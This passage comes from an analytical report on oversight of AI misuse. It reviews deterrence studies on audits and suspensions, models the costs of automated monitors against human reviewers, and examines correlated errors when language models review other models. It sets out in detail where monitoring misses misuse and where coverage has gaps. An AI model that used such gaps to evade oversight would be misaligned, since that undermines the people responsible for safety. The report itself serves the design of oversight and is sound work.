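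The audit probabilities in the letters were far higher than any an AI company could apply to all its users. The letters also came from an authority that can fine people and has their home addresses. The experiment shows that a personal announcement can change behaviour, but we can't assume that a line in a chatbot's terms of service would do the same.

Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with ones that had not. Those audited before had 8% less corruption and were 20% more likely to face later legal action. The paper attributes the fall in corruption mostly to officials expecting worse consequences, particularly in the courts, and less to the risk of losing an election.

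The 8% does not include any effect the lottery had on municipalities it had not yet selected. If the prospect of selection made every mayor more honest, both groups in the comparison would improve equally, and the difference between them would not change. This deterrent effect is the one an AI company wants from random audits, because it can read only a small share of accounts in any month.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) also studied the effect of having been inspected. California's safety regulator inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries, and the researchers matched 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator could have inspected but did not. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, with no detectable loss of jobs. However, an inspector who points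 out a missing guard rail makes a workplace safer even if its owner never meant to break a rule. The result therefore applies more to businesses that have left an account badly protected than to people who intend to do harm.

A random audit of AI use may not produce this second kind of effect. A taxpayer or factory owner will almost certainly notice an audit, but AI users usually never learn that a reviewer has read their conversation and found it harmless. The company would have to tell them afterwards, which might reassure some users but alarm many more.

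### How long the effect lasts

*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) uses data from random audits covering more than 53,000 British tax returns. Audited people declared more tax for at least five years, but the effect shrank over time, and it shrank faster for kinds of income that vary a lot from year to year.

This pattern fits an explanation based mainly on information rather than fear. After an audit, the tax authority knows roughly what a person earns, so a large drop in a stable kind of income would look suspicious. The information is less useful for judging income that fluctuates. The change in reporting also came only from people whose returns had contained errors, not from those the auditors had cleared.

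An AI company could get a similar benefit from reading an account thoroughly once. If reviewers learn that a customer is a vaccine laboratory and what its usual work looks like, they can notice later when that work changes. The benefit would fade much sooner than in tax audits, because customers can change how they use a model from week to week.

In the hospital trial, the four warned employees who reoffended did so between 20 and 70 days after their first offence. These intervals show no sign that the warning wore off, but there were only four cases, and the hospital had little time to observe employees it flagged in July.

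### Moving to what nobody checks

Officials in the Indonesian villages seem to have replaced some theft with favouritism. When they expected an audit, they gave more of the project's jobs to relatives of the people running it. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that one form of corruption can replace another. He could observe this shift only because his team also recorded who got the jobs.

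This is a problem for an AI company that judges its audits by the misuse they find. Suppose it starts random audits on its chatbot, and detected scams there fall by half. The scammers may have stopped, or they may have moved to a coding tool the company does not audit, a competitor's service or an openly released model. The chatbot's audit results would look the same in each case. The company can at least check its other products, and perhaps exchange information with competitors about closed accounts.

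Some displacement is harmless or even useful. Misusers who move from a strong model to a much weaker one will probably do less damage, even with the same intentions. Similarly, an official who gives his nephew a job instead of stealing gravel may cost the village less, in which case the shift does not cancel the gain from reduced theft.

### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people much more effectively than the severity of the punishment, because a harsh sentence doesn't deter people who don't expect to be caught. He finds little evidence that making long prison sentences longer deters crime.

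The experiments mostly fit this conclusion, except that even an audit that is sure to take place does not make punishment certain, and people may expect to escape it. Almost all of the warned hospital employees stopped, although none were punished during the trial. The village officials in Indonesia were certain to be audited, but much of the theft continued. The difference is probably that the hospital's email proved that it had identified the offence, while the auditors in Indonesia rarely found proof of one.

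*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* reports on a survey of employees at one medical centre in Taiwan. The expected certainty of a sanction had less effect on their intention to follow the privacy rules if they already thought that the hospital monitored them closely. Perhaps people who feel watched need less reminding of the sanction. But the researchers asked a convenience sample about intentions and did not observe behaviour, so this is weak evidence of what people would do.

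For AI companies, Nagin's conclusion favours short suspensions that reliably follow misuse over permanent bans that rarely do. Severity still matters, because losing an account for a day barely affects an anonymous user and so is a weak deterrent even when it is nearly certain. Permanent bans also keep people from using the service until they find another way in.

Companies could add social penalties, like the public meetings in the Indonesian villages. El Destape's *OpenAI endurece los límites de ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI is working on a way to notify parents who have linked their accounts with their children's when it suspends a teenager for repeated conversations about violence. A teenager may well mind that more than the suspension. But parents would also be notified of false alarms, so the company has a reason to have a person check first.

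### Monitoring and goodwill

Monitoring can also make people less willing to cooperate. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, showed this in a laboratory game. One player had 120 points and could give some to a second player, who received double the amount. The second player could first set a minimum or leave the choice free. First players gave 23 points on average when they were free to choose, but 17.5 when they had to give at least 10. Most people who reacted badly to the minimum saw it as a sign of distrust.

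In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. Some people again gave less when the other player controlled them, but the loss was usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of control. The call-centre experiment supports this finding. Many of its workers cheated more when checking seemed to ease, but they should have cheated less if checking had made them dishonest.

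The laboratory game is also quite different from an audit. Its minimum openly limited everyone's choices, whereas a random audit leaves users free to ask what they like and affects only those whose conversations reviewers read. Most customers also give an AI company money, not effort they could withhold. Resentful customers might cancel or avoid sensitive topics, but the game measured neither.

Goodwill matters more among an AI company's own employees because they notice strange behaviour by colleagues, report mistakes and work on the safeguards. A company can't force them to do any of this by reading their logs. The call-centre result suggests that decent treatment and monitoring can support each other. A company could tell its staff what it reads and why, apply the same rule to executives, and quickly clear people if an audit was a false alarm.

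### Warnings and suspensions for AI users

None of these experiments involved people using AI models. If an AI company has tested whether random audits deter its users, it has not made the result widely known. Companies have published more about warnings and suspensions, but they mostly describe what they do, not how users respond.

The most detailed recent example is OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, which introduced the warnings and 24-hour pauses mentioned earlier. The warning also explains the consequences of continuing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI took advice from Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania, who had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. The report gives no results from that trial and does not say that it took place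 on ChatGPT. Its figures, such as the 48% fall in flagged images, measure how well OpenAI's image classifier detects abuse, not whether the warnings prevent it.

The pause may also be less certain than the announcement suggests. OpenAI writes on its help page that it may suspend an account in some cases, and gives no standard length, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. The user gets an email with the reason and length of the suspension, and can appeal. If Nagin is right about certainty, it matters whether nearly everyone who triggers the warning loses access or only a few do.

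Research on other websites gives some reason to expect an effect. Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Therapeutic and Deterrent Messages on Internet Users*, set up a decoy website that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography. They randomly assigned 474 young men who tried to enter it to see one of three warnings or none. About three quarters of those who saw no warning went on, compared with 35% to 47% of those who saw one. One warning aimed to deter and two offered help, and all three reduced entry, so the interruption or the offer of help may matter as much as the threat. The researchers measured only whether the men entered that site, so some who turned back may have looked elsewhere.

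ChatGPT users could also move to products that don't show the warnings. The warnings appear on personal accounts on the web and on phones, and to people who have not signed in. They do not yet cover business and education accounts, voice mode, the desktop apps or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026). OpenAI could look for displacement by checking whether similar requests rise in those products after a warning. It would also need to look for new accounts, since it has acknowledged that some people banned for illegal activity try to return by opening them.

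A little evidence suggests that people follow an AI model's advice to seek help. According to Infobae, a director at the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, said that people referred by a chatbot already often contact its helpline. That shows that some users act on a referral, but not how many ignore it.

OpenAI could learn much more by randomising the pause. Everyone who triggered a warning would see it, but only a random half would also lose access for a day. The company would need about 3,300 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in repeat attempts from 10% to 8%. It would also have to count attempts on linked accounts, or it would mistake people who came back under another name for people who had stopped.

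A trial of random audits would be harder to run. The company could tell random groups of customers that it will read 0%, 5% or 20% of their accounts, as the Danish letters did with tax, and then audit at those rates. It would also have to measure misuse equally well in every group, whatever audit rate it had announced. This seems feasible for spam. But if one account in 10,000 were involved in serious misuse and audits halved that number, the company would need about 480,000 accounts in each group for the same 80% chance of detecting the change, and someone would have to check every account thoroughly. For misuse as rare as bioterrorism, no company is likely to have enough cases for a trial to show whether audits deter anyone.

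## Dividing a budget between automated and human oversight

Even without a trial of how audits affect AI users, a company has to decide how much to spend on monitors and reviewers, and what the reviewers should read. It can compare its options by adding up what misuse costs and what it costs to prevent it:

total cost = monitor compute + reviewers' time + harm from missed misuse + harm during delays + cost to honest users

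Honest users bear the cost of wrongful bans and pauses. They also lose some privacy whenever a stranger reads their conversation.

### What three designs cost

The service in the earlier example handles 10 million interactions a day, ten of which are misuse. One monitor flags about 10,000 interactions, and a second cuts these to 108. At five minutes a case, reviewers would need about 834 hours a day to read everything the first monitor flags, but nine hours to read what is left after the second monitor.

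Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations reportedly earn over $50 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. This is well above the usual rate for content moderation, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. These contractors rate the quality of answers and don't look for misuse, so their pay is only a rough guide to the cost of misuse review. At $50 an hour, a five-minute reading costs about $4.17.

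The other prices below are illustrative. Serving an interaction costs one cent, the first monitor adds 1% to that, and the second costs one cent per flag. Each case of misuse does $10,000 of harm, and a quarter of that harm occurs before a reviewer reaches the case. An honest user suffers a loss worth $2 when a person reads their conversation. Reviewers are assumed to recognise every real case of misuse.

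| Cost per day | No oversight | One monitor, people read every flag | Two monitors, people read what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor compute | $0 | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| Reviewers' time | $0 | $41,700 | $450 |
| Harm from missed misuse | $100,000 | $10,000 | $19,000 |
| Harm during delays | $0 | $22,500 | $20,250 |
| Cost to honest users | $0 | $20,000 | $200 |
| Total | $100,000 | $95,200 | $41,000 |

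With one monitor, the company does barely better than if it did nothing. With two monitors, harm makes up 96% of the total cost and reviewers' pay makes up about 1%, so faster reviews would help much more than cheaper ones. Halving the harm done during review delays would save about $10,000 a day, more than 20 times what the reviewers earn.

The best design depends on how harmful the misuse is. The second monitor wrongly dismisses about 0.9 real cases a day. If each of those cases did more than about $90,000 of harm, it would be cheaper to drop the second monitor and have people read all 10,000 flags.

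The best way to divide the budget also depends on what the monitors cost. An overhead of 1% is in line with Anthropic's newest cascade, but the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2025 had an overhead of 23.7%. In this example, that would be $23,700 a day, over 50 times the reviewers' pay in the last column.

Monitoring AI agents can cost more because each task involves many actions. Total tokens measure this cost imperfectly because providers usually charge less for text that a model has recently processed and can reuse. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, putting an untuned gate in front of the auditor cut total tokens by 29%, but new input rose slightly, from 24,800 to 26,300 tokens per run. The tuned gate reduced both total tokens and new input. In two simulated multi-agent systems, it cut the auditor's tokens by more than 80% and still flagged every attack.

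### When a case is worth reading

Reading one more case adds the cost of the reading, c, and removes whatever harm the review prevents. If p is the probability of misuse and h is the harm that a review can still prevent, the total cost falls when

p × h > c

In the example, h is $7,500, because a quarter of the $10,000 in harm has already happened. Reading a case costs about $6: $4.17 in pay and $2 for the user's privacy. A case is therefore worth reading if the probability of misuse is above roughly 0.08%.

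| Interactions | Probability of misuse | Harm prevented per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Still flagged after both monitors | 7.5% | $560 |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 0.09% | $6.74 |
| Flagged by the first monitor, dismissed by the second | 0.009% | $0.68 |
| Never flagged | 0.00001% | under $0.001 |

If reviewers recognise only 70% of the misuse they read, reviewing the first monitor's flags prevents $4.72 of harm per flag and is no longer worth the cost. Reviewing the flags left after both monitors still prevents nearly $400 of harm per flag.

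A company can use the same comparison to decide when to hire more reviewers. If reviewers work down the ranking and reviewing the last case they have time for still prevents harm that outweighs the cost of the review, the company has too few reviewers.

Expert reviewers cost more, but they might also prevent greater harm. Under the Redwood Research proposal, experts would read perhaps 1% of queries to a biology service that charges five times the normal price. At $4.17 per review, this would add about four cents to the average cost of a query, which the higher price would roughly cover if a query normally costs one cent. But if a virologist earned $200 an hour and took half an hour per case, reading 1% of queries would add a dollar to each. The company would then have to charge far more, or have less specialised staff read the cases first. Greenblatt and Shlegeris also suggest a fixed monthly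 fee, since each additional user may bring fixed costs.

### Two hundred readings a day

Suppose the company has enough reviewers for 200 readings a day, or just under 17 hours of work. The queue takes 108, and the table compares three ways to use the remaining 92, assuming that reviewers recognise 70% of the misuse they see.

| Where the 92 readings go | Size of the pool | Average time to find one case |
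|---|---|---|
| All interactions, at random | 10 million a day | 220 years |
| Flags that the second monitor dismissed, at random | 9,900 a day | 6 months |
| Verified high-risk accounts | 2,000 | 7 weeks |

The last figure assumes that someone is misusing one of the 2,000 accounts, that a tenth of that account's messages are harmful, and that the reviewer samples ten messages in each five-minute reading. If misuse were no more likely in these accounts than in others, reading them would also find almost nothing. The reason to choose them is that their users can do more damage and, because the company knows who they are, have more to lose.

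With 92 readings a day, reviewers check each high-risk account about once every 22 days. If they choose accounts at random, someone who misuses an account for five days has about a 10% chance of being caught, and someone who misuses it for a month has about a 47% chance. Both exceed the 4.8% that would deter a verified customer in the earlier example. If the company spread the same readings over the whole service, the chance that anyone would read even one of a person's 100 harmful queries would be less than 0.1%.

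The 92 readings cost about $140,000 a year in pay, or just over $200,000 including the loss of privacy. If each case does $10,000 of harm, the audits would have to prevent about 20 cases a year to be worthwhile. If one misused biology account could do millions of dollars of damage, preventing one case every few years would be enough.

### Which assumptions matter most

The plan depends on having readings left over from the queue, and small changes can use them up.

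| Assumption changed | Cases in the queue | Readings left | Days between readings of a high-risk account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 92 | 22 |
| Second monitor keeps 2% of false flags, not 1% | 208 | 0 | – |
| Each reading takes ten minutes | 108 | 0 | – |
| Each reading takes two minutes | 108 | 392 | 5 |
| Misuse is ten times as common | 181 | 19 | 105 |
| The monitors catch half as much misuse | 104 | 96 | 21 |
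| There are 20,000 high-risk accounts | 108 | 92 | 217 |

Doubling either the second monitor's false positive rate or the reading time would leave reviewers no time for audits. A loss of recall is easy to overlook because it reduces their workload only slightly, even though the company would miss three times as much misuse.

A company that audits only when reviewers have spare time would stop auditing whenever its monitor started raising more false alarms. Reserving some readings for audits avoids this, but then some flags go unread. With 208 flags in the queue, reading a flag still prevents about $290 of harm on average and costs about $6, so the company should hire more reviewers rather than choose between the queue and the audits. A fixed limit of 200 readings makes sense only if suitable reviewers are hard to find, which is more likely for virology than for scam emails.

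### Inspectors' choices compared with chance

Regulators face the same choice between inspecting suspicious sites and inspecting at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India. It covered 960 industrial plants, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments on policy. The regulator had to inspect each of 481 plants at least once in the first quarter of the year, and each had a 66% chance of another inspection in each later quarter. The regulator could not choose which of these plants received the extra visits.

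The extra random inspections more than doubled the total number of visits, but the plants complied only slightly better. Duflo and colleagues suspected that random visits found too few of the worst polluters. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten. The researchers simulated other policies with a model based on the experiment and estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

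In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied inspections by OSHA, the US federal workplace safety agency. OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates, and many of its local offices inspected a random selection from these lists. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. Using machine learning, the researchers estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces likely to have the most injuries would have worked nearly as well.

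An AI company might likewise get most of the benefit from ranking cases by expected harm, without estimating how much of that harm a review could prevent. But this works less well for misuse that is already over. An unsafe factory goes on injuring people until somebody fixes it, whereas reviewing a finished exchange about a pathogen may come too late to prevent harm.

An OSHA inspection cost about $3,400, or around $1,400 per injury prevented, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, puts more weight on the analysis the researchers specified in advance. That analysis found only 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over four years, or about $4,250 per injury prevented, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. This estimate is conservative because it does not adjust for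 later inspections of workplaces in the comparison group.

Both studies support spending most of a review budget on targeted cases. Targeting should help an AI company by much more than a factor of two or three, because serious misuse is so much rarer than pollution or workplace injuries. In the example, an interaction that both monitors flag is about 75,000 times as likely to be misuse as one chosen at random. OSHA's lottery also drew only from dangerous workplaces, so it resembles an audit of high-risk accounts more than one of all traffic.

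But Duflo and colleagues also found that the Gujarat regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so a dirty plant it believed to be clean could go a long time without a visit. The OSHA researchers could estimate which inspections would help most because a lottery had chosen some of them. Random selection is therefore worth some of the budget even when it prevents less harm today than targeted selection.

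In the OSHA study, workplaces just above the cutoff for a list were about 31 percentage points more likely to have an inspection in that year or the next than those just below it. Among workplaces that inspectors did not visit, Johnson and colleagues found no difference in later injuries between the two sides of the cutoff. OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on a list until an inspector arrived, so the higher risk gave them no reason to change. An AI company that starts auditing its high-risk accounts without telling their users should expect no deterrent effect on users it has not yet audited.

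### What review costs in privacy

In the example, reviewers read the conversations of about 192 people a day who have done nothing wrong, or 70,000 a year. If the loss to each person were valued at $100 instead of $2, the audits of high-risk accounts would cost the equivalent of $3.5 million a year. The queue would still be worth reading, because a case would need only a 1.4% chance of being misuse to justify review.

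Many users seem not to expect human readers. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (404 Media, September 2026), Cox reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. The contractors summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise possible answers. This work is separate from OpenAI's review of conversations for signs of violence.

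The contractors see no usernames, and OpenAI runs conversations through software that removes personal information. But the software can miss unusual identifiers or remove too much, especially in short texts. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which may include where they live. Smith (2025) reports in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that Meta's contractors have had similar access and saw details such as users' real names.

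Quality rating could also work as a cheap form of audit. OpenAI's instructions tell contractors to escalate conversations that raise safety concerns. If 300 contractors each read 40 conversations a day, they would see 12,000, 60 times as many as the reviewers in the example. But the sample would not be random, because users can turn off the setting that allows this use of their chats, and it is off by default for business and education customers. Someone careful who was misusing the system would probably turn it off. Escalating a conversation helps stop misuse only if someone at the company can trace it to an account.

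Misuse reviewers can also work without seeing names, but they need more context than quality raters do. They may have to know that a user works at a vaccine laboratory, and software that removes personal details may delete that fact. The Redwood Research proposal accepts some redaction but notes that privacy could prevent this kind of review on a company's main service. Its preferred answer is to tell people that what they send to powerful models is not private, much like an email to a contractor.

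Microsoft exempts customers from human review only if they apply and meet extra criteria. Automated checks still cover them, though possibly less accurately, and Microsoft notifies them of suspected abuse. Suppose a tenth of the traffic in the example came from exempt customers. No one would then review about 11 flags a day, of which 0.8 on average would be real. The company could act on the flags alone, which would usually mean accusing an innocent customer, or wait for a pattern. Waiting is reasonable for spam but dangerous for a biology service, so exemptions for such a service should be much harder to get.

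Rules on keeping logs also limit what audits can cover. If a company keeps logs for 30 days, the period Anthropic chose for its most capable models in June 2026, 92 readings a day can cover at most 2,760 accounts before some records disappear. The 2,000 high-risk accounts fit within this limit if reviewers work through them in order. If reviewers instead choose accounts at random each day, about a quarter will go unread in any 30 days. The company could choose most accounts in order and a few at random.

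Stored logs can also reach people who have no role in detecting misuse. Until 26 September 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely because of its legal dispute with *The New York Times*. The following month, the newspaper was still demanding that OpenAI keep some data from that period, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

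### What review does to reviewers

Reading about abuse and violence can harm reviewers. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US content moderators who said their work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Text may be easier to cope with than video, but a reviewer at an AI company can still spend a day reading about child abuse or planned murders.

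Better monitors reduce the hours of reading but concentrate the disturbing material on fewer people. Reading all the first monitor's flags would take about 104 full-time people, who would each see a real case roughly once every 12 working days. After the second monitor, one or two people see all eight real cases every day. The company can share the queue among more people and have each spend part of the day on audits, where nearly everything is harmless.

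Mixing random audits into the queue of flagged interactions would lower the share of real cases from 7.5% to about 4%. This would make the reviewers' day easier, but experiments on rare targets suggest they would probably miss more cases, so it may be better to keep the audits in separate sessions. The cost of a reading should include counselling, shorter shifts and the option to refuse certain material, as well as wages.

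### Replacing reviewers with language models

Having a language model read the remaining 108 flags would save only $450 a day, because the second monitor already provides most of the savings by removing the other 9,900 from human review. But on a service with ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, the same error rates would produce about 28,000 flags a day, and replacing the reviewers with a language model would save about $43 million a year.

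Automating decisions could save more by reducing delays than by cutting reviewers' wages. In the example, harm during delays costs 45 times as much as reviewers' pay, and a model can judge a case within seconds. The company could get much of the benefit of faster decisions by letting the model pause an account immediately and having a person decide soon afterwards whether to ban it.

The main risk is that the reviewing model will make the same mistakes as the monitor. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide.

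To express this as a number of independent judges, Hossain and colleagues used the formula

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For these three models, it gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. On 300 pairs from a dataset about safety, a majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their average individual accuracy of 71%.

Buying models from different companies does not prevent them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines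 AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, so the problem may grow.

How much shared errors matter depends on what the second model reads. If it reads only flagged interactions, the ones the monitor missed never reach it, so shared misses do no extra harm. Shared false alarms are the problem in this case, because the second model may confirm flags it should reject. If it confirmed half of the 100 false flags in the daily queue, the company would sanction about 50 innocent users a day along with eight misusers.

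In an audit of unflagged traffic, shared misses matter most. If the monitor misses a share a of all misuse and the second reader misses a share b, the share that both miss is

a × b + ρ × √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b))

The table applies this to a monitor that misses 10% of misuse. The correlations for the two real types of model come from Hossain and colleagues, who measured a correlation of 0.07 between frontier models and smaller, openly released ones. The person's error rate and independence are assumptions.

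| Second reader | Share of all misuse it misses | Correlation with the monitor's errors | Finds, out of 10 cases the monitor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model with independent errors | 10% | 0 | 9 |
| Similar frontier model | 10% | 0.56 | 4 |
| Smaller open model | 35% | 0.07 | 5 or 6 |
| Person | 30% | 0 | 7 |

A less accurate reader can therefore be a better auditor if its mistakes differ from the monitor's, though the smaller model would probably raise many more false alarms. People may also make some of the same mistakes as the monitor, since a carefully disguised request can fool both. The correlations come from comparing the quality of answers, so they could be higher or lower for misuse.

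Cheap monitors may also make the same errors as expensive ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built to make decisions. When one of the cheaper models was confident but wrong, the language models repeated nearly all of its errors, and cascades that combined the two kinds of model gained little. Anthropic's cascade of a probe and a text classifier did better, but on different tasks, so a company has to measure how much its monitors' errors overlap on its own traffic.

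Models can still read far more interactions than people can. A similar frontier model that read all 10 million interactions would find about 0.8 of the 1.9 cases that the two monitors miss each day, while people who read 92 random interactions would find practically none. But even a 0.1% false positive rate would add 10,000 flags, so the company would need another way to narrow them down.

A sensible division is to have models do most of the reading and people check samples of what the models confirmed and what they dismissed. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes models share. If people judged 20 of the 108 daily flags without seeing the model's verdicts, the company would have about 600 comparisons a month. It could tell fairly quickly whether the model was confirming too many false flags. It would learn much less about missed misuse,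 because only about 45 of the 600 would be real cases, and none would come from traffic the monitors never flagged.
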